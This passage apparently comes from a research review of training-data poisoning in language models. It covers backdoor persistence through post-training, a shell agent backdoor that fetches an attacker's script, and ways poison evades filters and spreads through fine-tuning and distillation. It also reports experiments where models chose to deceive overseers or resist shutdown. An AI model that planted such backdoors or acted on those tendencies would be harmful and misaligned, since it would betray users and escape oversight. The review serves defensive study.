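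Fluent text can also carry a preference that no reader would notice, at least in fine-tuning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. One remaining answer describes an API, the part of a program that other programs can call, as "A software intermediary." Models fine-tuned on these answers still began to name the United Kingdom as their favourite. The method builds on subliminal learning, but the preference also passed between models from different developers.

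Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. In one, a language model with a full description of the attack looked for poisoned answers. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. They also trained a classifier on known examples to sort answers into five groups, one clean and four poisoned in favour of different subjects. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The same kinds of defence did stop standard poisoning attacks.

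The result does not carry over easily to pre-training. In most of the experiments every example was poisoned, and in those that included clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Someone with a few web pages could not poison a large enough share of a web corpus, but a company that sells machine-written training data might be able to.

For web corpora, it is more worrying that poison can be ordinary prose with a visible but unremarkable message. Hu and colleagues point out that such documents have no fixed template for a defender to filter on. However, they inserted their poisoned documents after curation, so they did not test any filters.

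### Detectors designed for poison

Some newer defences look for patterns across a whole dataset. A few planted examples have to push the model in the same direction, so they may have something in common even if each looks harmless. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to datasets of captioned images.

Suppose an attacker captions photographs of the society's iron bridge with the name of another bridge. TraceGuard compares each photograph's caption with the captions of the most similar images. If most of those captions have the right name, a planted one will differ from them. The method also looks for phrases that recur in many captions, and tests whether deleting a phrase makes a caption more consistent with those of similar images. It combines six such measures into several rankings of the examples, and looks for examples near the top of more than one. The defender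 doesn't have to train the model first, or know what the attack is or how much of the data is poisoned.

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard in 19 set-ups, where it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. After this filtering, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the set-ups. But TraceGuard missed some attacks designed to evade it, and it removed clean examples from datasets that had no poison. If the same rates held for the corpus of a billion documents, it would leave 400 of the 25,000 poisoned ones and discard about 54 million clean ones. It also relies on comparing images with text, and a plain-text corpus has no images.

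Detectors did much worse on text that users contribute for fine-tuning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied a contributor who wants the finished model to reveal other people's questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of those questions that one model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%.

Furukawa and Oprea tried several existing methods for detecting anomalies and filtering data. They scored each by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best method scored 0.378 and missed most of the poisoned examples. These examples were sensible questions on the same subjects as the rest of the dataset, so an anomaly detector had few differences to detect. By default, they made up about 2% of the dataset. An attacker could expect to poison a far smaller share of a web corpus, so detection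 there would probably be even harder.

### What filtering does achieve

Filtering makes training more efficient, which is the main reason developers use it, and they would keep their filters even if nobody ever tried to poison a corpus. When Reflection AI replaced DCLM's quality classifier with its own, ordinary training would have needed on average 1.35 times as much computing power to reach the same result on general web text.

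Filters also remove crude poison. They caught the jumbled texts in *Winter Soldier* and most pages from Nepenthes and Iocaine. Removing duplicates works against attackers who reuse their text. Common Crawl captured the blogger's trap 179 times but got only 55 different documents. Attackers can avoid this by generating new text for every page, as Poison Fountain does.

Filters mainly make attackers do more work when the poison is better. This may deter someone who writes comments by hand, but probably not someone who posts them with a program. A filter can have this effect without detecting poison, because it removes poisoned pages along with other pages. In the HALFLIFE tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed Olmo 3's filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments.

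Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether the libraries a program uses exist, whether the program works, and whether factual claims are true. Checking that a library exists is easy but catches only a few of the errors. Running billions of programs or verifying every claim on the web is unrealistic, so developers would have to choose which sources to check that thoroughly.

Another suggestion is to use public disclosures to decide which addresses to exclude. A developer who had blocked the three addresses disclosed on Reddit would have avoided all 564 documents without judging any of them. But a list of known addresses would not include a site whose owner quietly forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain, because the output is served from the site's own address, next to genuine pages.

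## Does pre-training poison survive later training?

A poisoned document that gets past the filters will influence pre-training, but developers usually post-train a model before releasing it, on far less data, which they usually choose with more care. A poisoned corpus would matter much less if clean post-training reliably removed the effects of the poison. In some experiments so far, a backdoor worked almost every time after post-training, while in others the planted behaviour nearly vanished.

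### How a behaviour can outlast clean training

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes a model give 1874 as the opening year of the history society's bridge whenever the question contains a certain odd string. The developer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tunes the model on 100,000 good answers to ordinary questions. None of the examples contains the string, so none directly corrects what the model does when the string appears.

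The clean examples can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because the same weights produce all of the model's answers. For one small training step, the effect on the planted answer is roughly

Δ log *p* ≈ η (*g*<sub>planted</sub> · *g*<sub>clean</sub>).

Here *p* is the probability of the planted answer when the trigger is present, and η is the learning rate. Each *g* is a gradient, the direction to move the weights to make an answer more likely. One gradient is for the planted answer and the other is for the clean example's answer. If the two directions oppose each other, the product is negative and the backdoor gets weaker. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was.

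A later training example about baking bread probably does little to the bridge backdoor, but one that gives the bridge's correct year works against it. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is much more exposed to later training, because safety training largely consists of harmful requests followed by refusals, and adding the trigger changes a request by only a few tokens.

A low success rate after post-training doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone from the weights. The model may have learned to answer differently in a chat while keeping the old association for other kinds of text. Further training by somebody else might then bring the behaviour back. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues which found that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pre-training. Most poisoning experiments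 measure only how often the behaviour appears, so they don't show whether post-training removed it or only suppressed it.

### Four attacks on chatbots

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pre-training and then measure what remained after post-training. (This is the experiment with a fixed 0.1% share of poison that Souly and colleagues later questioned.) They trained models in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with the poison at random positions. They then post-trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers and on safe replies to harmful requests, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training.

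The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and a chatbot. Developers mark the turns of a conversation with a chat template, a fixed set of markers, and an outsider cannot know which template a future model will use. Zhang and colleagues therefore borrowed the templates of five other models. They planted four behaviours, each in separate models:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Measure | Result after post-training |
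|---|---|---|---|
| Answering with nonsense | Yes | Share of answers that another model found very hard to predict | Up to 100% |
| Repeating the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt that leaked, taking the best of 10 attempts | More than a handwritten attack got from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe answers | No consistent increase |
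| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Which of two opposite answers the model found more probable | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

Repeating the prompt sounds harmless, but companies often put confidential instructions or documents there.

The nonsense backdoor survived best, and without the trigger the poisoned models wrote no more nonsense than clean ones. Of the four behaviours, Zhang and colleagues tested only this one at lower poison rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% of tokens as at 0.1%, and it was still clearly present at 0.001%. The lowest rate is a million poisoned tokens, only about 2.4 times as many as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a similar backdoor.

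Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. The nonsense backdoor far exceeded that low standard. The shift in beliefs was partial, but it appeared even in the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, which in one published answer generated the false statement that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

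Safety training stopped the models from complying with harmful requests, as expected when it trains directly against the planted behaviour. But it did not remove everything they had learned about the trigger. When the trigger followed a harmful request, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text, which unpoisoned models did not do. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour. They leave open whether a more capable model would keep it after safety training.

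Their result contrasts with an earlier one by Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors survived safety training. That team installed the backdoors by fine-tuning a pre-trained model on a large amount of malicious data, which someone who can only plant web pages could not do.

### Training directly against the backdoor

In an appendix, Souly and colleagues tested training against the planted behaviour itself. Their backdoor made a model switch to German, as a harmless stand-in for misbehaviour. To simulate alignment, they fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which a developer could do without knowing the trigger.

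With 2,000 such examples, the attack success rate in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model fell almost to zero, whether or not the team had first fine-tuned the model on 52,000 general instructions. The team also tried the method on GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning. A hundred examples brought the success rate below 30%, and 1,000 left it slightly above zero.

This test favours the defender because the corrective training targets the exact behaviour that was hidden. Developers already train models against harmful compliance, so in practice that training would also work against a backdoor of that kind. But they would have no reason to train against an unexpected change of language, or a preference for one make of printer, unless they already suspected it.

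Ordinary training can also weaken a backdoor, though slowly. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on the poisoned examples and the matching refusals, then on harmless questions and answers alone. After 100,000 of the harmless examples, the backdoor was almost gone. When they continued Pythia's pre-training on clean text, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much text as the one before.

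How long a backdoor lasted also depended on how the poison was arranged in the training batches. Three arrangements all produced a success rate of nearly 100% at first, but the backdoors faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's strength straight after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to its later strength. Souly and colleagues say they did not test persistence through realistic post-training, so their experiments do not show whether the nonsense-producing backdoor from 250 documents would survive in a finished chatbot.

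### Product preferences after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation with short texts like the comments in their HALFLIFE study. The texts covered three pairs of rivals (two carmakers, two aircraft manufacturers and two vaccine makers) and favoured one company in each pair. For each pair, the team wrote 60 questions with answers, planted 40 of them and kept 20 for testing. They measured preference by comparing the probability of an answer favouring the chosen company with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference.

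They trained five sizes of model, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. Afterwards they fine-tuned all of them in the same way on clean chat and safety data, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. The table shows how far the poison raised the score at a rate of 0.1% of tokens, and how much of that rise remained:

| Parameters | Rise before fine-tuning (points) | Rise after fine-tuning (points) | Share kept |
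|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison affected models of all sizes about equally at first, but the larger models kept much less of the effect. What they kept may be little more than noise, because each pair of companies had only 20 test questions and the amount of poison no longer made a clear difference in the largest model. That model's score stayed 2.3 points above the clean model's at a poison rate of 0.001%, 3.3 points above at 0.01% and 2.6 points above at 0.1%.

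The trend with size is surprising because the largest model had seen 20 times as much poison as the smallest, and its fine-tuning was much shorter relative to its pre-training. Both differences might have led it to keep more of the planted preference. Perhaps larger models learn more from each fine-tuning example, as they do in pre-training.

Part of the drop from 19.0 to 2.6 points may also come from a change in the test. Before fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues put the questions in the same format as the poison. Afterwards they used the model's chat template, which the poison had never contained. Some of the preference may therefore have survived fine-tuning but failed to carry over to the new format.

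The team also compared texts labelled "User" and "Assistant" with texts labelled "Q" and "A", and with texts that had no labels. All three worked about equally well before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model was 2.6 points for "User" and "Assistant", 2.2 for "Q" and "A", and −0.3 for unlabelled texts. The unlabelled texts look most like ordinary comments and would be the hardest to filter out, but they had no lasting effect at this size. In the smallest model, they had the largest lasting effect, at 9.0 points.

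### A backdoor in a command-line agent

An agent is a model whose output can act on a computer, for instance by running commands, so a backdoor in an agent can do more than produce bad text. Hu and colleagues built an agent that turns requests into shell commands. They tried to plant a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time, and so decide what the attack does long after training has ended.

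Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work and code. The second was DPO on about 9,400 pairs of answers chosen for safety, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check. They ran each configuration three times.

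One kind of trigger tested was a string that never occurs in normal text, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page or a message. The other was any file path containing the name of a certain company. Users at that company might type such a path themselves, so the attacker would not have to do anything once the model was in use.

For each trigger, the team gave the finished agents about 1,000 prompts and made 32 attempts at each. They counted an attempt as a success if the output contained the planted command. The figures are averages over the three runs:

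| Parameters | File path: at least one success in 32 | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least one success in 32 | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt figure suits an attacker who has many chances and needs only one success. For a person making one request, the single-attempt figure is the better measure of the risk. The two also show how unevenly the backdoor works. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a single-attempt rate of 10.9% would produce at least one success in 32 attempts for

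1 − (1 − 0.109)<sup>32</sup> ≈ 98%

of prompts. The measured figure was 51.9%, so the successes cluster on some prompts, and nearly half of the prompts never set the backdoor off.

Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in random seed. With the file-path trigger, results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model varied less, from 87.9% to 96.7%.

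Supervised fine-tuning made this backdoor easier to detect. Right after pre-training, the file-path trigger had an average success rate of 30.2% on the largest model, and only 1.3% in one of the three runs. After fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that before fine-tuning, the model had not learned the agent's chat format, so it could not carry out what the poison had taught it. A developer who tested the model only before fine-tuning might have missed the backdoor.

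The next two stages hardly changed the result, which was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. However, the DPO stage was light, with only about 220 weight updates at one-fortieth of the fine-tuning learning rate. The reinforcement learning made the agent's commands much more accurate, but it used few tasks and penalized moving far from the starting model. The poison's survival through all three stages is therefore weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, and much longer training could have a different effect.

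Normal tests would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks, and they produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of attempts at ordinary tasks without the rare string. Clean models never produced it.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects different requests as well as different triggers. The prompts with file paths were setup requests, for which downloading and running a script can be a natural step. For the rare string, the team used unrelated tasks, such as checking files or processes, and rejected any that involved downloading or installing. They reported no control that used setup requests with another company's path, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect depends on the company's name and how much on the kind of request.

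The wording of the poison mattered at least as much. In the successful attacks, the documents stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in the style of ordinary technical writing. Hu and colleagues also tried conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much as Zhang and colleagues had done. In the largest model, these conversations had a success rate of only 3.2% for the file path and close to zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that a conversation teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite. A stated fact may last longer because clean post-training teaches the agent to use its tools without contradicting the fact. The factual documents also came in 50 styles and the conversations in 20, so greater variety could explain part of the advantage.

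These results required about 500,000 poisoned documents, a rate of 0.1%. Graf and colleagues' estimate for comments implies that someone would need nearly 400 million attempts to get that many into a corpus. With 50,000 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts fell to 0.8%. The 1.4% that Hu and colleagues measured with 2,500 documents corresponds to about 22 of some 32,000 individual attempts. Both figures come from single runs, which probably explains why the smaller dose had the higher rate. All five runs with 250 documents ended at zero. The team did not test the most dangerous combination, the largest model with the file-path trigger, at any dose between 250 and 500,000 documents.

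### Why the results differ

Whether a planted behaviour survives depends largely on whether later training opposes it. Zhang and colleagues planted the nonsense and the harmful compliance at the same rate and used the same post-training. The nonsense survived, but the harmful compliance did not, because the post-training included thousands of refusals that opposed it. Souly and colleagues removed the German backdoor from Pythia by training against German answers. Hu and colleagues included safety examples, but these presumably never dealt with a company's file paths, so they did not train the agent to drop the connection.

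The product preferences fit this account less well. Chat and safety data probably contains little about Citroën and Renault, yet fine-tuning removed most of the preference. The result also fits poorly with the belief shift that Zhang and colleagues found after two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Repetition may have made the preferences fragile. For the largest model Graf and colleagues trained, the poisoned 0.1% of the corpus came to about 52 million tokens, all from 40 short texts. If each text had around 50 tokens, the model saw each one about 26,000 times. It may have learned the wording better than the opinion, and the wording would help little in a chat with a different format. Hu and colleagues spread one rule over half a million documents on thousands of topics. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues also used only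 40 questions for each comparison. An experiment that varied the number of distinct texts while keeping the number of tokens fixed could show how much repetition matters.

The studies also set different standards for success. The product-preference test counts even a slight change in probability, including when the model would never produce the favoured name unprompted. The agent test requires a complete command with the right address, which is much harder, but it allows 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest agent succeeded about half the time with the file path and less than 2% of the time with the rare string. The headline figure of 92.7% and the remaining 2.6 points therefore cannot be compared directly.

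The studies seem to contradict each other on model size, but the ranges of sizes they tested barely overlap. Larger models kept less of the product preference and more of the agent's backdoor, while Zhang and colleagues found a clear increase with size only for repeating the prompt. The steepest decline in the product preference came below 709 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues tested only one model that small.

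Their extra runs are another reason to be cautious about the effect of model size. When they trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on a smaller, 40-billion-token corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts. With ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, the same model had averaged 4.0%, and its best run had reached 9.4%. The smaller corpus may have helped the attack, or the single run may have been lucky. Either way, something other than model size changed the success rate more than going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters did for this trigger.

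### Writing about AI in the corpus

Documents can also shape a finished model when nobody intends an attack. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on such writing makes a model more likely to choose the same behaviour. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens in mid-training.

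The team trained one model on the ordinary corpus. For a second, they removed documents about AI and unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent beings, about 9% of the web text. For two more, they added machine-written documents to the ordinary corpus, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems always chose well in one model's added documents and always chose badly in the other's.

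Tice and colleagues tested the models by describing a situation and offering two actions. The aligned action respected the intentions of the people in charge, while the misaligned one was something like deceiving them or resisting a shutdown. Before post-training, the model trained on the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the filtered corpus, 51% with the bad examples and 9% with the good ones. On a second set of questions, for which the team had written no matching documents, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6% and the bad examples made no difference.

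All the models then went through the same post-training, with more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers. The difference from pre-training largely survived. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus.

Unexpectedly, after post-training, the model trained on the bad examples throughout chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. When they added the bad examples only late in training, however, the harm lasted through post-training.

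None of this is poisoning in the usual sense, and the share of added text was ten times the highest poison rate used by Zhang and colleagues, Graf and colleagues or Hu and colleagues. The strongest evidence also concerns machine-written text. The evidence on ordinary writing about AI comes from the comparison with the filtered corpus, and the filter removed a lot of other text along with the stories of AI misbehaving.

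The effects of pre-training may have persisted more easily in this study than they would elsewhere. Tice and colleagues point out that their safety data mostly dealt with users who ask for harmful content, while the test questions were about deception and power-seeking. Post-training therefore did little to counter what the test measured. The team also trained each model only once and used questions with only two choices, so the results show a tendency in the models' answers, not how an agent would act.

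### Larger models, mid-training and combined attacks

In these experiments, no model that went through both poisoned pre-training and clean post-training had more than 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack's success rate rose with every increase in size. Three sizes are weak evidence for that prediction, and the results for product preferences suggest the opposite. Leading developers may also use far more reinforcement learning than the 200 tasks in this experiment, and it is unclear whether that would weaken a backdoor.

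The backdoor and preference experiments also left out mid-training, which developers now commonly use. Clean mid-training might weaken a backdoor, as continued pre-training did in Pythia. But Olmo 3's mid-training set includes high-scoring pages from the web crawl, so a poisoned page that scored well could appear again when it has the most influence. Late-training experiments by Tice and colleagues make this a serious possibility. They added good examples only in the last 1% of training, using about a tenth as many as in the full version. After post-training, the model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were present throughout.

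The planted behaviours were also simple. The agent had to reproduce one fixed command, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether poison could teach it to adapt a command to the machine it is running on. They are more worried about coding agents that insert a different subtle flaw into each program. To do this, the model would have to combine the planted goal with programming skill, and these experiments do not show whether that combination would survive later training.

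In all of the pre-training experiments, the later training stages used clean data. An attacker who could also poison the post-training data, perhaps through a company that sells machine-written examples, might use the pre-training corpus to teach the model the relevant facts and then use a few post-training examples to teach it to act on them. This attack might need fewer or less conspicuous post-training examples than one on post-training alone.

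Large developers could answer some of these questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose that they plant harmless backdoors in their own pre-training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones still work in the finished model. Researchers could also test backdoor detection methods on these models, because they would know which backdoors had been planted.

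## How do faults in one corpus reach other models?

A fault in a corpus can affect people who never used it, because developers reuse datasets, fine-tune released models and train on text that models have written. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021), in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, call such chains data cascades, meaning compounding events in which a problem with data causes harm downstream. Of the 53 people they interviewed who build AI systems in India, East and West Africa and the United States, for fields such as health and farming, 92% reported at least one cascade. The problems were often hard to see and slow to appear.

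An upstream error can silently affect later phases, but whether it reaches all of them depends in large part on whether the later developer copies the data, the weights, or only some of the model's output.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The simplest route is a corpus that several developers share. LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, was a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), mainly by comparing hashes of the images with hashes of known material. The search found many hundreds of known images, along with new candidates that outside parties then verified. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* reports a total of more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of them externally confirmed.

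It is well documented that the images were in the dataset and that the developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators, trained on parts of it. It is less certain that these images are why some versions can produce abusive imagery. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says the images probably had some influence but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. A case study by the child-safety group Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), lists both causes for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without separating them. It adds that offenders have fine-tuned some models derived from that version on abuse material, so those models have a further cause, unrelated to LAION-5B.

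LAION-5B was easier to correct than the models trained on it. LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024 (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied hashes of known child sexual abuse material, which LAION compared with hashes of its own images without opening any of them. LAION had computed its own hashes in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues described how someone could swap the images behind a list of links. After the comparison, it removed 2,236 links, more than half of which were probably dead.

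LAION also removed tens of millions of other samples that its filters rated as risky. Anyone with a dataset derived from LAION-5B can compare it with the new release and delete the samples that are missing from that release. The comparison doesn't reveal which links are illegal, because millions of harmless ones were removed with them. But the new release helps only if people with old copies hear about it and act, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to recall when no central authority hosts the data.

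A trained model contains no list of links to compare with a cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face only the day before the cleaned dataset came out. Runway described this as a planned retirement of unmaintained models. Thiel had called for "tainted models" like this one to be withdrawn. Withdrawing a model does not affect copies that people have already downloaded or the models they have built from them.

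### Tokens from a counting forum

Models can also share a tokeniser. Its developers build the list of tokens from strings common in a sample of text, and that sample may differ from the corpus on which a model later trains. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that some GPT-3 models, when asked to repeat certain strings, gave a different word, evaded the request or insulted the user.

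Several of the strings were usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per post. The tokeniser's sample probably contained a great many of these posts, so the names got their own tokens. The model's corpus probably contained hardly any, so training barely adjusted the weights for those tokens. This is an inference from the names, because OpenAI has not published either collection of text. If it is correct, the fault came from a mismatch between the two samples, and removing junk from the corpus may have made it worse.

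GPT-2 and GPT-3 used the same list of tokens, so both had the fault even though OpenAI trained them on different corpora. Later OpenAI models use a different list without these particular tokens, but Land and Bartolo (2024) found barely trained tokens in many other developers' models.

### Fine-tuned descendants

Fine-tuning a released model costs far less than pre-training a new one, so popular models have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, some many generations deep, and finds that related models resemble one another. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026), which covers more than 2.5 million models, combines several kinds of metadata to identify parents because no single field is complete. Some models have more than one parent, because developers can merge the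 weights of several models. Someone who learns that a base model is faulty therefore can't count on finding all its descendants.

In *BadPre* (2021), Chen, Meng and colleagues showed that fine-tuned models can inherit a backdoor from their base model. They used an earlier kind of language model, which learns by filling in missing words, and replaced the correct answer with a random word in sentences that contained a trigger. Models that they fine-tuned from this base for various tasks then made mistakes when the trigger was present. The attacker did not need to know the tasks in advance. *UOR* (2023) argues that the attack only disrupts a model's performance and cannot make it give an answer the attacker chose.

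Newer tests use chosen behaviours, and the results differ widely. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), backdoors in agents still worked more than 90% of the time after developers fine-tuned the agents on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples. But 25% or 50% of the original fine-tuning data had been poisoned, so these backdoors were unusually strong from the start. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the success rate of a backdoor that reveals confidential instructions fell to about 40% after fine-tuning on an unrelated classification task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model with a clean parent, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the backdoor.

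An attacker can design a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted one in a coding model with 7 billion parameters. After a later developer's clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 20% of the time, but 74% of the time if the attacker had first refined it to last. Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning did not lower either figure. The researchers link survival to the backdoor's initial strength and to how little its gradients conflict with those of clean training.

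An inherited behaviour can also change. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a second backdoor on top of an existing one in 115 experiments. The second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the old trigger survived but set off the new behaviour.

In the newer tests, the attacker supplied the model or poisoned its fine-tuning data. The closest evidence on faults that start in a pre-training corpus comes from the studies of post-training, where the nonsense backdoor of Zhang and colleagues and the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues survived. A second developer's fine-tuning is the same kind of training but often narrower, so it will probably leave more of the base model's faults in place.

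### Distillation from text and from probabilities

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. It may see only text that the teacher wrote, or it may also see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. In the second case, training typically reduces a measure of the difference such as

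Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*v*) log [*p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>student</sub>(*v*)],

added up over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Text contains only the token the teacher chose. The probabilities also reveal what it nearly chose, so a backdoor that makes a refusal slightly more likely can leave a mark even if the teacher never refuses.

Even so, most ordinary backdoors do not pass to students. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested six teachers with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The teachers complied with between 10% and 93% of the requests that contained the trigger. Their students, which had access to the teachers' probabilities, complied with less than 6%. Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, and these triggers hardly ever appear in distillation data.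 When De Muri and colleagues designed backdoors to survive distillation, up to about 60% of the attacks on students succeeded, although students of clean teachers in that experiment already complied with 10% to 20% of harmful requests.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared text with probabilities. Their teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger, and the students never saw a poisoned example. The table shows how often the students refused triggered requests after distillation on everyday prompts:

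| Student | Trained on the teacher's text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |

These figures are for the most effective of four triggers, which the team modelled on those of De Muri and colleagues, so they do not show that an ordinary backdoor would transfer as easily. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports a similar transfer in models that process images, also without a trigger in the student's training data. It mainly covers students from the same model family as the teacher and does not explain the mechanism.

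A crawler collects the text a model produces but not its output probabilities. A backdoor with a rare trigger is therefore unlikely to spread from one model to another through the web unless both the trigger and the planted answer appear in that text.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested what happens when they do. Their teachers had a backdoor that produced a fixed refusal, and 150 of the 3,000 prompts for distillation contained the trigger. For comparison, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. They measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the exact trigger minus the average rate with six similar strings:

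| Student's family | Position of trigger | Selectivity with teacher | Selectivity without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End of prompt | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | End of prompt | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | End of prompt | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | Random | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama | Random | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.537 | 0.098 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost entirely from the 150 examples. A developer who found the backdoor in one of these students and replaced only the teacher would get the same fault again. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed its teacher, but mostly for the teacher's text. Its selectivity was 0.398 when it trained on that text without the probabilities. Training without a teacher used the same triggered examples, so the gain must have come from the clean answers. Sumit and colleagues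 suggest that a student learns a related model's style more easily than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the poison.

The students' backdoors differed from their teachers'. Qwen teachers refused 99% of the time when a prompt ended with any of the six similar strings, compared with 44% for their students. The Gemma students with a randomly placed trigger were less precise than their teachers, refusing after 26% of the wrong strings instead of 14%. A test that used only the exact trigger would have missed both changes.

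### Preferences in unrelated data

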